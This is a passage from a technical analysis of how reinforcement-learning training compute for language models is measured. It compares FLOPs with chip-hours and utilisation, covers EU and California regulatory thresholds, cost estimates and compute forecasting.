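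Comparisons between individual runs can also change when they are based on FLOPs instead of updates. With "if–then" rules at a depth of 96, the model needed 80 updates with prompts of about 3,000 tokens. With the richest logic at a depth of 8, it needed 98 updates with 744-token prompts. The first run needed fewer updates but processed over three times as many prompt tokens. Which run used more FLOPs depends on the length of the answers.

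The close match between FLOPs and GPU-hours is weaker evidence for FLOPs as a measure of training compute than it looks, because every run in the GPU-hours column used the same eight B200 chips, the same software and the same 8,192-token limit on answers. Utilisation therefore probably varied little. Runs on different systems, or with much longer answers, could have the same FLOPs and very different GPU-hours. The fit for GPU-hours also used fewer runs than the other fits.

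### What the law counts

In the EU and California, how FLOPs are counted can decide which legal duties apply to a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, which brings stricter duties, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOPs. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) explains that, under a recital of the Act, this total includes compute used to enhance the model before deployment, including through synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

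Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, in particular any that directly contributes to weight updates. This covers the training half of an RL run without much doubt. The nearest rule for generation concerns synthetic data that is not public. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it should count the compute used to generate all 100. By the same reasoning, it should count the compute for discarded rollouts and for rollouts in groups without a learning signal.

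The European Commission also tells providers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision, which settles the choice between 8-bit and 16-bit weighting. Other choices remain open:

- Providers need not count compute used to train reward models or value functions, such as PPO's second network. *Neural Thickets* charges 14N per token for PPO, of which 6N is for that network, so a provider could leave out over 40% of the total. The exclusion does not mention the compute used to run a judge during RL, which the general rule would seem to include.
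- Providers need not count the recomputation of intermediate results to save memory. A provider could argue that this covers KV caches that the system deleted and rebuilt. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that excluding recomputation and discarded work lets developers keep substantial compute out of their totals.
- The guidelines give the rule of six for large dense models. A footnote says that attention is negligible if a model has many more parameters than a twelfth of its context length in tokens. But attention's share depends on the model's width, so the footnote probably confuses width with parameter count. The 20-billion-parameter model in the example would pass this test even with a context of a billion tokens, although attention already adds 46% at 20,000.

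The Commission allows an error margin of 30% and asks providers to document their assumptions. Several of the choices in the table above each change the total by at least that much.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. The total also counts integer as well as floating-point operations, so a developer can't lower it by generating rollouts in an 8-bit integer format.

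### Estimating from the hardware

The Commission lets providers either count operations or estimate them from hardware use. The estimate uses the formula from the first section, which multiplies the number of chips, seconds, peak FLOP/s and utilisation. If the number of chips changes during a run, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds the results. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* compares the two methods and points to the need for standard ones.

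Chen, Parker and colleagues used the hardware formula for Thomson-1.0-Large. Thomson Reuters built the model by further training the open model Qwen3.5-397B on B200 chips, for which the report uses a 16-bit peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. This training consisted of more pretraining, then training on pairs of better and worse answers, then two stages of RL. During RL, 32 extra chips ran the judge models that scored the rollouts.

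| Stage | Chips | Hours | Utilisation | FLOPs (10²¹) | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 128 | 284 | 85% | 250 | 36,300 |
| Answer pairs | 64 | 16 | 66% | 5 | 1,000 |
| RL stage 1 | 208 | 64 | 35% | 38 | 13,300 |
| RL stage 1, judges | 32 | 64 | 35% | 6 | 2,000 |
| RL stage 2 | 224 | 137 | 56% | 140 | 30,800 |
| RL stage 2, judges | 32 | 137 | 56% | 20 | 4,400 |
| Total | | | | 460 | 87,800 |

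RL accounted for 57% of the chip-hours and 44% of the FLOPs. The judges used about 13% of the RL chip-hours, and a quarter of the chips in the first RL stage of the smaller Thomson model.

Chip numbers and hours come from records, but the utilisation figures are much less certain. Chen, Parker and colleagues measured utilisation while training the smaller model, which started from Qwen3.6-35B, and applied the results to a model about eleven times as large. Their RL figures are 35% ± 16.5 points and 56% ± 19.3 points. If the true averages could be anywhere in those ranges, RL took between 1.3 × 10²³ and 2.8 × 10²³ FLOPs for the same chip-hours. The judge chips did a different job from the others, but the table gives them the same utilisation.

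The 85% for pretraining is far above the 30 to 50% that Epoch AI considers typical. Monitoring software often reports the share of time a chip was running any program, which can be high while MFU is low. If the Thomson figures measure this, the FLOP total is too high. By contrast, *EngGPT2* (2026), on an Italian model, applied the same formula with a measured MFU for each stage. Its post-training took 4,000 A100-hours and came to 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, about 8% of the chips' peak.

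Chen, Parker and colleagues note that their estimate is about 2.2 times what a uniform 30% utilisation would give. They call the 30% assumption conservative, but for a legal threshold the cautious choice is the higher total. Either choice puts this run well below 10²⁵ FLOPs, because even at 100% utilisation the chips could have performed only 7.1 × 10²³.

A bigger omission from the report's total is the compute that went into Qwen3.5-397B before Thomson Reuters began its own training. The Commission's annex says a provider should include the compute behind any existing weights it starts from, though the guidelines have separate rules for companies that modify other companies' models.

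Extra idle time doesn't change the operation count, but it inflates the hardware-based estimate if the utilisation figure isn't updated. Suppose the invented update from earlier, with its 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, takes five minutes on 64 H100s. The chips could have performed 1.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs in that time, so their utilisation is 7.4%. If a slow sandbox holds up one rollout and the update takes ten minutes, the operation count is still 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs and doesn't reflect the extra hardware time. The hardware formula with the old 7.4% gives 2.8 × 10¹⁸, although the chips did no extra arithmetic.

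The formula gives the right answer only with the new utilisation, 3.7%. But measuring MFU for the whole run already requires counting its FLOPs. If the utilisation comes from another run or a rule of thumb, the estimate is off by the same factor as the utilisation.

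## What share of peak capacity do whole reinforcement-learning runs reach?

The hardware formula needs one utilisation figure for the whole run, covering both the generator and the trainer and including the time chips spend waiting. Developers rarely publish this figure for RL, but several publish MFU for pretraining, and some give enough detail about their RL runs for others to estimate it.

### Pretraining and RL at the same developer

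Engineering Group, an Italian company, gives an unusually full breakdown for its mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters. It trained the model on up to 512 A100 chips, and *EngGPT2* lists these figures:

| Stage | A100-hours | Average MFU |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 235,000 | 21% (31% at best) |
| Long-context training | 2,000 | 14% |
| Mid-training on selected data | 12,000 | 8% |
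| Post-training | 4,000 | about 8% |

The last figure comes from the calculation in the previous section. The company says only that post-training stayed well below 10% of peak capacity, which it attributes to text generation, frequent synchronisation, evaluation and small batches. Post-training accounted for 1.6% of the chip-hours and 0.6% of the FLOPs.

This is weak evidence about RL in particular. Engineering Group's post-training also included supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers without generating any. Mid-training, which was ordinary training on existing text, also reached only 8%. The company attributes that low figure to how it processed and masked the data.

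Reflection AI trained Beam on a far larger scale. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives an MFU of 21% for pretraining at steady speed and 18% averaged over all steps, including the slow ones after restarts. Mid-training reached 13.7% with contexts of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% with 512,000. The report lists no MFU for RL, though RL was probably the larger job. Pretraining used 6,144 chips for 21.9 days, or 3.2 million chip-hours. The RL campaign used about 10,500 chips for about four weeks, or about 7.1 million chip-hours if all were in use throughout.

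The campaign generated over 100 million rollouts, and Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters. At the usual 8 FLOPs per active parameter per token, every 10,000 tokens of average rollout length adds roughly 0.33 percentage points of utilisation. Reflection AI doesn't state the average length, but it would have to be about 100,000 tokens for the campaign to reach 3% and about 300,000 to reach 10%. Counting attention and cache rebuilding would raise utilisation at any given length.

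*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes Evon, Gnani's model for Indian languages, and allows a closer estimate. Gnani continued the pretraining of an open model at an MFU of 25 to 27% and ran supervised fine-tuning at 31 to 33%, all on H200s. The paper gives no MFU for RL, but it reports that RL took 763 GPU-hours for 40 updates of 2,048 rollouts each. In the last update, the median rollout had 2,527 generated tokens, and the 95th percentile was 10,276.

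Evon has 3.3 billion active parameters. If every rollout had been the median length, the run would have needed 5.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, or 0.2% of the chips' peak capacity over 763 hours. At the 95th-percentile length, it would have needed 0.8%. Prompts and tool output would add to these figures, but even if every rollout had filled the 49,152-token limit, computation with the weights would have used only about 4% of capacity.

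Gnani's speed tests of the finished model partly explain this. One H200 handling eight requests at once wrote 1,059 tokens per second, using about 0.7% of its peak arithmetic speed. The RL run also had about eight rollouts per chip, if it used the 256 chips in its saved configuration. At the tested speed, a chip would write eight rollouts of median length in about 20 seconds, but an update took about four and a half minutes on average. Most of that time therefore went to other things, probably including slow rollouts, training and start-up. A small model spread over 256 chips is an extreme case, and Gnani had little reason to optimise a run that lasted three hours.

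### Different things called utilisation

The Thomson model's figures for RL, 35% and 56%, may not be MFU, which could explain why they seem to contradict all of this. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) notes that "GPU utilisation" can stay high while MFU falls.

MFU can also mean different things. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) credits PaLM, Google's 2022 language model, with popularising the measure. In pretraining, all the chips do the same job, so there is little doubt about which chips and hours to include, but in RL both are open to choice.

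Kang and colleagues, who built ThunderSync, define their measure precisely:

trainer MFU = training FLOPs ÷ (step time × combined peak FLOP/s of the trainer chips)

The step time runs from the start of the rollouts until the generator has the new weights, so it includes all of the trainer's idle time, which lowers the result even though they call it "trainer active MFU". The numerator leaves out the FLOPs of generation, and the denominator leaves out the generator chips. Adding generator chips to such a system would shorten the trainer's wait and so raise its MFU, even if the new chips were mostly idle.

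Other software, such as the open-source framework veRL, leaves out the waiting and calculates model FLOPs utilization (MFU) over the weight updates alone. *Planner-R1* (2025) calculates a FLOP total from veRL's MFU and notes that the total excludes generation and the reference-model pass. Suppose a run generates and trains on the same chips, updates take 10% of each step, as they did for Kimi K2, and veRL logs an MFU of 40%. Over the whole step, the updates use 4% of the chips' capacity. Generation adds about 1.3 percentage points if it needs a third as many FLOPs as training. *Diffusion FLOPs / MFU* documents verl-omni, a related tool for image-generating models. It describes a second figure for the pass that recalculates probabilities, but none for the reference model.

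*CCL-Bench 1.0* measures time in two ways. For recordings from the PyTorch software, it divides by the length of the whole step. For recordings from Google's XLA software, it divides by only the time when the counted operations were running, which excludes any gaps between them.

Developers also disagree about which operations to count. Reflection AI uses the rule of six for Beam and leaves out attention, which it puts at about 2% of the arithmetic in pretraining. Gnani's throughput figures show how much the omission matters for long contexts. The table's middle column gives the MFU Gnani reports, with attention included, and the last column recalculates it with the rule of six.

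| Context length (tokens) | Tokens per second per chip | MFU with attention | MFU by the rule of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 10,826 | 25% | 22% |
| 131,072 | 6,563 | 27% | 13% |

Utilisation was slightly higher on long texts when attention was counted, but fell by two-fifths under the rule of six. Some of the fall in Beam's MFU during mid-training may therefore reflect the counting method, and RL on long tasks has the same problem. *Performance metrics*, part of the documentation for the MaxText training library, warns that MFU figures from two programs are comparable only if both count FLOPs identically. Programs may differ, for example, in whether they count comparisons with later tokens, which a language model masks out. Excluding these halves the FLOPs counted for attention.

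MFU leaves out recomputation, which can also make a large difference. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* describes a video model that repeated its whole forward pass during the backward pass. Its developers calculated an MFU of 26%, or 33% when they counted the repeated work, which was close to the 34% indicated by the chips' hardware counters. Beam's pretraining needed no recomputation, but its long-context RL recomputed everything. The RL trainer performed about four FLOPs for every three that the rule of six counts, so its MFU would understate how much of the chips' capacity it used.

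MFU also depends on the peak speed in the denominator. Kang and colleagues ran the same workload on H200s, which have a peak of 989.5 trillion FLOP/s, and on B200s, which have a peak of 2,250 trillion. With ThunderSync, trainer MFU was 51.0% on the H200s and 45.9% on the B200s, even though each B200 did about twice as much arithmetic per second. The MFU of a generator that uses 8-bit numbers is twice as high when measured against the 16-bit peak as against the 8-bit peak.

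### From the trainer to the whole system

If a trainer's MFU covers the whole step, waiting included, it converts to a figure for all the chips:

whole-system utilisation = trainer MFU × trainer's share of the chips × (1 + *g*)

Here *g* is the ratio of generation FLOPs to training FLOPs, and the formula assumes all the chips have the same peak speed. The ratio is one-third when a system trains on every token it generates, and higher when it discards some rollouts.

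In the first Qwen3-235B experiment by Chen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, the trainer ran on a quarter of the 256 chips at an MFU of 10.5%, so training used about 2.6% of the whole system's capacity. The run discarded 60% of its rollouts. If the discarded rollouts stopped almost immediately, *g* is one-third. If they ran as long as the others, the generator did 2.5 times as much computation and *g* is five-sixths. Whole-system utilisation was therefore between 3.5 and 4.8%.

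That assumes the 10.5% includes the time the trainer spent waiting, which was 30% of the run. Chen and colleagues don't say whether it does. If it covers only the working time, the average over the whole run is 7.4%, and the result for the whole system is 2.5 to 3.4%. The published speeds fit either reading. By the rule of six, rollouts would be about 26,000 tokens long if the 10.5% MFU covers the whole run and about 18,000 if it covers only the working time. Both are below the experiment's limit of 32,000.

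The estimate also uses the 16-bit peak for all 256 chips, although the generator used 8-bit numbers. Using the 8-bit peak for the generator lowers the range to 1.4–2.7%. Counting the arithmetic of rebuilding caches after weight updates, which the estimate omits, would raise the result. A range of 2–5% seems a fair summary. The earlier estimate of 12% for a two-trillion-parameter model covers only decoding and doesn't account for waiting or discarded work.

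The same conversion gives very different results for the ThunderSync experiments, in which half the chips trained and half generated. The table uses an assumed *g* of one-third, because these runs trained on all their rollouts and reused caches between turns.

| Run | Trainer MFU | Estimated whole-system utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, Qwen3-235B | 10.5% | 2–5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, synchronous | 12.2% | 8% |
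| GLM-4.7-Flash, ThunderSync | 20.0% | 13% |
| Qwen-3.8-27B, synchronous | 24.0% | 16% |
| Qwen-3.8-27B, ThunderSync | 45.9% | 31% |

At 31% of peak capacity, this RL run used its chips more efficiently than EngGPT2, Beam or Evon did in pretraining, partly because each model fitted on a single server and the system discarded no rollouts. The model also wrote at most 1,024 tokens per turn over up to 300 turns, so much of each rollout probably consisted of tool output, which chips process efficiently. The SemiAnalysis run spread a much larger mixture-of-experts model across many servers, and its trainer kept moving data in and out of ordinary memory to make room. Large RL runs probably resemble the SemiAnalysis run more closely in these respects, though a well-funded developer could tune its system much further.

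### What the assumption does to a cost estimate

Analysts who convert FLOPs to money have to choose a utilisation figure for runs that they know little about. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula for Epoch AI:

cost = FLOPs ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

They apply it to the published models of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, and compare the result with what the companies told investors about their research spending. They take an H800's peak as 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, unless the developer says it trained in 8-bit precision, and its price as $1.50 to $3.00 per hour. For pretraining they use 15 to 35% of peak, which is below Epoch AI's usual range because the H800 has slower connections than the H100.

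For RL, the main text gives a range of 5 to 20%, but the appendix, which describes the simulation behind the results, gives 1 to 10%. The simulation draws utilisation from a log-normal distribution, which is symmetrical in ratios rather than differences, and treats the ends of the range as the 10th and 90th percentiles. The median is therefore 10% for the main text's range and about 3.2% for the appendix's. Using the appendix's range instead of the main text's makes a typical RL run about three times as expensive.

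For an RL run of 10²⁴ FLOPs, the formula gives:

| Utilisation | GPU-hours | Time on 10,000 H800s | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4 million | 6 days | $2–4 million |
| 10% | 2.8 million | 12 days | $4–8 million |
| 5% | 5.6 million | 23 days | $8–17 million |
| 1% | 28 million | 117 days | $42–84 million |

The doubling within each row comes from the price. The twentyfold difference between the top and bottom rows comes entirely from the utilisation figure, and both rows are within the ranges that Denain and Wu consider plausible for RL. The SemiAnalysis estimate fits the range in the appendix better than the one in the main text. Evon's RL run is below both ranges, and the best ThunderSync run is above both.

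Denain and Wu also draw a single RL utilisation figure in each round of the simulation and apply it to every model, reasoning that utilisation depends mostly on the market and the period. That is hard to accept for RL, because the runs above all date from the same year and their estimated utilisation ranges from under 1% to 31%. Part of the spread comes from the model and the task, which an analyst might know, and part from how the developer divided the chips, which outsiders seldom learn.

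### Pretraining falls short of 40% too

A common assumption is that pretraining reaches around 40% of peak. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), for example, bases its conversion from FLOPs to GPU-hours on the 38 to 43% that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 on H100s. Llama 3.1 uses all its weights for every token, whereas EngGPT2, Beam and Evon are mixture-of-experts models, which do less arithmetic per token and have to pass tokens between chips to reach the right experts. Pretraining for these three ran at 18 to 27%. NVIDIA's benchmark for Qwen3-235B-A22B falls in the same range, at about 24%.

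Even these figures overstate the share of peak capacity that pretraining uses, because they usually leave out the time when nothing was running. Beam's pretraining covered 23.8 trillion tokens, which takes 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs by the rule of six. The 6,144 chips could have performed 2.6 × 10²⁵ in 21.9 days, so the run used about 13% of their capacity. The job recovered from interruptions 103 times. A typical recovery took 9.7 minutes to reach the first new step and another 34 minutes to return to 90% of normal speed. Reflection AI also used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 days. Steps that contributed to the final model took up 77% of the elapsed time, although that share rose to 92% in the last fifth of the run, after the engineers had fixed several problems.

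The gap between pretraining and RL depends on which pretraining run and which RL run are compared. The SemiAnalysis RL run used its chips 8 to 16 times less efficiently than pretraining at 40% of peak, and 4 to 9 times less efficiently than Beam's steady 21%. Using Beam's 13% would narrow the gap further, but that figure includes interruptions, which the RL estimate does not.

The effect on a whole training run is smaller than those factors suggest. If RL accounts for a fifth of a run's FLOPs and reaches 4% utilisation, it takes 71% of the chip time when pretraining runs at 40% utilisation, and 56% when pretraining runs at 20%. If RL instead matched the best ThunderSync run, at 31%, while pretraining stayed at 20%, it would take 14% of the chip time, less than its one-fifth share of the FLOPs.

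## Can FLOPs still be used to compare models and forecast compute?

A developer planning a training run usually has a fixed number of chips for a fixed number of months and decides how to divide their time between pretraining and RL. That decision changes the FLOP total even when the hardware stays the same. If *r* is the share of chip time that goes to RL, then:

total FLOPs = peak capacity × [(1 − *r*) × pretraining utilisation + *r* × RL utilisation]

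Peak capacity is the number of FLOPs the chips could perform in that time at full speed.

If utilisation is 40% in pretraining and 10% in RL, a developer that uses a tenth of its chip time for RL averages 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 10% = 37% of peak capacity. If RL gets half the time, the average falls to 25%, and RL accounts for only a fifth of the FLOPs. The FLOP total is then about a third lower, although the developer uses the same chips for the same time.

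### An apparent slowdown

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) that the world's AI chip capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. If a developer's chip capacity grows 3.3-fold in a year while RL rises from a tenth to half of its chip time, its FLOPs grow only 2.2-fold. Someone who tracked only FLOPs would see the doubling time lengthen from 7 months to more than 10 and might conclude that the developer's expansion had slowed.

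The size of the effect depends on the two utilisation figures, and the measurements in the previous section allow several combinations:

| Pretraining utilisation | RL utilisation | Change in FLOPs on the same chips | FLOP growth if capacity grows 3.3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | −32% | 2.2-fold |
| 40% | 4% | −40% | 2.0-fold |
| 20% | 10% | −21% | 2.6-fold |
| 20% | 4% | −35% | 2.2-fold |
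| 20% | 31% | +21% | 4.0-fold |

The last row uses the best ThunderSync run, and there the shift towards RL looks like an acceleration.

The distortion lasts only while the RL share is changing. Once RL settles at half the chip time, FLOPs again grow as fast as the hardware, but from a lower base. If the developer later cuts RL back to a tenth, its FLOPs jump by 48% on the same chips. A similar shift back toward pretraining may have happened in 2026. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), written in early April, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that the gains in Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model code-named Spud came substantially from larger or better pretraining, whereas the progress of 2025 was concentrated in skills that suit RL. Neither company has said how it divided its chip time.

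Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. A developer whose hardware grew 2.5-fold while RL went from a tenth to half of its chip time would report only 1.7 times as many FLOPs. An outsider could not tell from the FLOP totals how much of the slowdown came from chip supply and how much from the shift toward RL.

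### Did GPT-5 take less training than GPT-4.5?

Up to GPT-4, each whole-numbered GPT model from OpenAI used about 100 times the training compute of the previous one. According to the news site Transformer, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOPs for pretraining to continue that trend. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 probably used less than that model. New RL methods let developers cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold for the same performance, and OpenAI was under pressure to release a model quickly. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI therefore applied as much RL as it could to a smaller model.

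Whether the ranking also holds in chip-hours depends on two unknowns. Let *s* be the share of GPT-5's FLOPs that came from RL, and *k* the number of times busier the chips were in pretraining than in RL. If GPT-4.5 was almost entirely pretraining, then:

chip-time ratio = FLOP ratio × [1 + *s* × (*k* − 1)]

Both ratios are GPT-5's figure divided by GPT-4.5's. The table gives the FLOP ratio above which GPT-5 would have taken more chip time than GPT-4.5 despite using fewer FLOPs.

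| RL share of GPT-5's FLOPs | Chips 4 times busier in pretraining | Chips 10 times busier in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 63% | 36% |
| 50% | 40% | 18% |
| 80% | 29% | 12% |

If GPT-5 used half of GPT-4.5's FLOPs, half of them for RL, and RL ran at a quarter of pretraining's utilisation, GPT-5 took 1.25 times as much chip time as GPT-4.5. If it used a tenth of GPT-4.5's FLOPs, it took less chip time in every cell of the table. Epoch AI gave no figure for GPT-5's compute but judged that GPT-4.5's was very likely larger. The ranking is therefore fairly safe in FLOPs but much less certain in chip-hours.

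Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 in its final training run, but thinks GPT-5 probably used more when all development is counted. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute, which includes experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also points out that when a large model writes training text for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that trained the larger one.

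For many other models that went through heavy RL, there is no FLOP figure to convert. When a developer publishes no details, Epoch AI can infer training compute from benchmark scores, using models whose compute is known. When checked on known models, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI does not apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, because they use extra compute when answering. Epoch AI lists 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs for GPT-4.5, marked as low precision, and no number for o1, o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

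The unit of compute may also explain an oddity in the estimates for xAI's Grok models. Epoch AI gives 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOPs for Grok 3 and, in a 2026 summary of its findings, about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, the largest run it knew of. But in a chart from xAI's launch video for Grok 4, RL compute appeared to have caught up with pretraining compute. Assuming Grok 4's pretraining was as large as Grok 3's, the total should be about 9 × 10²⁶ if the chart compares FLOPs. If it compares chip time and RL ran at a quarter of pretraining's utilisation, the total is about 5.8 × 10²⁶, much closer to Epoch AI's figure. A threefold margin of error would cover both totals.

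### Task length plotted against FLOPs

The 2025 online discussion that produced the estimate for a two-trillion-parameter model also includes an attempt to predict AI progress from FLOPs. It used a plot of task length against Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The task lengths came from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and are the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in FLOPs was associated with tasks about 5 times as long. With only GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the fit was much tighter and the factor was 3.2.

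Extending the first line to tasks that would take a person 100 years gives about 10³⁵ FLOPs. The estimated maximum for a year of training is 10³¹, which assumes 90% utilisation, more than twice what Meta reported for Llama 3.1. The plot also mixes the effect of compute with that of better methods, as its author acknowledged. Qwen2 72B was trained with about as many FLOPs as GPT-3.5 but handles much longer tasks.

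One reader objected to reducing training compute to a single number. DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which both had RL on reasoning, lie above the trend line through the four GPT models. The total leaves out the ratio of RL to pretraining, which affects what a model can do, and nobody outside the companies knows the best ratio or how it changes with scale.

Measuring compute in chip-hours would not answer this objection. Epoch AI estimates that R1 used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs for pretraining and 6 × 10²³ for RL. If the RL ran at a quarter of pretraining's utilisation, it took as much chip time as 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs of pretraining. Counting it that way raises R1's total compute by a factor of 1.5, which on the GPT-only line predicts tasks only 23% longer. The larger problem is that a FLOP of RL and a FLOP of pretraining teach a model different things, and changing the unit doesn't fix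 that. The plot's author later stopped using the data because task lengths had grown faster since reasoning models appeared, and because there were no accurate FLOP figures for the newest proprietary models.

### How much RL is worth as much as more thinking time?

Toby Ord, of the University of Oxford, uses ratios of compute rather than totals in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025). He compares improving a reasoning model through more RL during training with improving it through more inference, which means letting the finished model write longer before it answers.

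The main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is about half as steep on a logarithmic scale, so RL compute would have to increase about 10,000-fold to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference. OpenAI's later chart for o3 is consistent with this, since a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute raised the score from about 26% to 88%. Ord also finds that o3, with ten times o1's RL compute, matched o1's performance using about a third of the tokens.

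Ord then converts this into GPT generations. Two earlier studies estimated that 100 times more pretraining gives about the same improvement as 1,000 times more inference. If RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, one generation's worth of progress takes a millionfold increase in RL. Increases that large were practical only while RL was a tiny part of the total. When RL goes from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, the whole run grows by about a tenth. Once RL and pretraining use equal compute, another tenfold increase in RL makes the whole run 5.5 times as large.

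Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that more inference is often the cheaper way to improve performance on tasks a model can already solve, but doubts the 10,000 figure. The slopes come from a handful of points on charts whose details OpenAI has not released. They also depend on the RL algorithm, and in one study at much smaller scale, a newer method had more than twice the slope of GRPO. OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently when it was a small share of the total, so later runs may well be more efficient. The reply also points out that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year, so the cost burden of long answers is less lasting than Ord suggests.

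#### Where the unit affects the argument

Low utilisation would shift the line on Ord's charts sideways without changing its slope, as long as the utilisation is constant. For example, if every RL run reaches 10% utilisation, a run with 100 times the FLOPs takes 100 times the chip-hours.

Differences in utilisation do not cancel when one adds RL to pretraining. If RL's utilisation is a quarter of pretraining's, taking RL from 1% to 10% of pretraining FLOPs raises the whole run's FLOPs by 9% but its chip time by 35%. At that utilisation, RL takes as much chip time as pretraining once it uses a quarter as many FLOPs, so the period in which RL can grow without adding much to the total ends sooner than the FLOP count implies. The difference may be only two or three months, though. That is how long RL compute takes to grow fourfold at the rate Epoch AI considered possible in 2025, which was tenfold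 every three to five months.

Chip time can grow faster than FLOPs when rollouts get longer. METR allowed o3 about 16 million tokens per task in one set of tests, and Ord guesses in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative) that about a million of these were output. Training on such tasks would need far longer rollouts than training on mathematics problems. In the Qwen3-235B-A22B example, increasing the context from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens multiplies chip time per generated token by 8 and FLOPs per generated token, including attention, by 2.5. If the average context grew that much while RL FLOPs grew 10,000-fold, the generator's chip time would grow about 32,000-fold.

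Inference has the same problem, because a longer answer also lengthens the context. By the same equations, a 100,000-token answer from Qwen3-235B-A22B takes several thousand times the chip time of a 1,000-token answer. For a model with a cache as small as the one Pope infers for Gemini, the factor would be close to 100. Measured in chip time, RL's disadvantage relative to inference could therefore be much smaller than Ord's figure. OpenAI's unit for the RL axis is unknown, so the published slopes can't simply be converted to chip time.

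### From chip supply to FLOPs

When developers keep the details of a run secret, forecasters start from the hardware and multiply:

FLOPs = chips in existence × developer's share × run's share × time × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of global AI compute in 2025. If the three split a quarter of the stock equally, each would have the equivalent of 1.25 million H100s. Suppose one of them uses a fifth of its chips for a four-month training run. At 16-bit peak speed, those chips could perform 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOPs, and at 40% utilisation the forecast is 1.0 × 10²⁷. If RL takes half the time and runs at 10% utilisation, the forecast drops to 6.4 × 10²⁶.

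Two estimates for Mythos use this method. Greenblatt assumes that a third of the roughly 500,000 Trainium 2 chips (Amazon's AI processor) in one of the data centres Anthropic uses ran for three months at about 30% utilisation, which gives 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. A comment under the post assumes chips equivalent to 200,000 H100s running for the same period at 40% utilisation, and gets 1.3 × 10²⁷. Most of the gap comes from the amount of hardware assumed, and the rest from utilisation. Both estimates use peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which is about twice the 16-bit figure. Using the 16-bit figure would roughly halve them, as would cutting utilisation from 40% to 20%.

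Neither calculation includes time for RL. If Anthropic spent another three months on RL with the same chips at 10% utilization, the run in the comment would use twice as much chip time but a quarter more FLOPs, for a total of 1.6 × 10²⁷.

Longer forecasts depend on the same assumption. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* concluded from projected supplies of chips and electricity that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOPs would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026) projects pretraining runs of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOPs in 2026, 2 × 10²⁸ in 2028 and 2.2 × 10²⁹ in 2031. If such a forecast assumes 40% utilisation throughout, but RL takes half the chip time at 10%, the developer needs 1.6 times the hardware to reach the same FLOP total. If capacity grows 2.5- to 3.3-fold a year, this delays the run by five or six months.

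Forecasters can also examine what drove past growth. Epoch AI divided the growth in training compute of leading models since 2018 into faster chips (1.4-fold a year), more chips (1.7-fold) and longer runs (1.5-fold). It left out utilisation because estimates existed for only 22 models and showed a rise of about 1.1-fold a year. If a developer raised RL from a tenth to half of its chip time in one year, its average utilisation would fall by a third, enough to cancel about four years of that trend.

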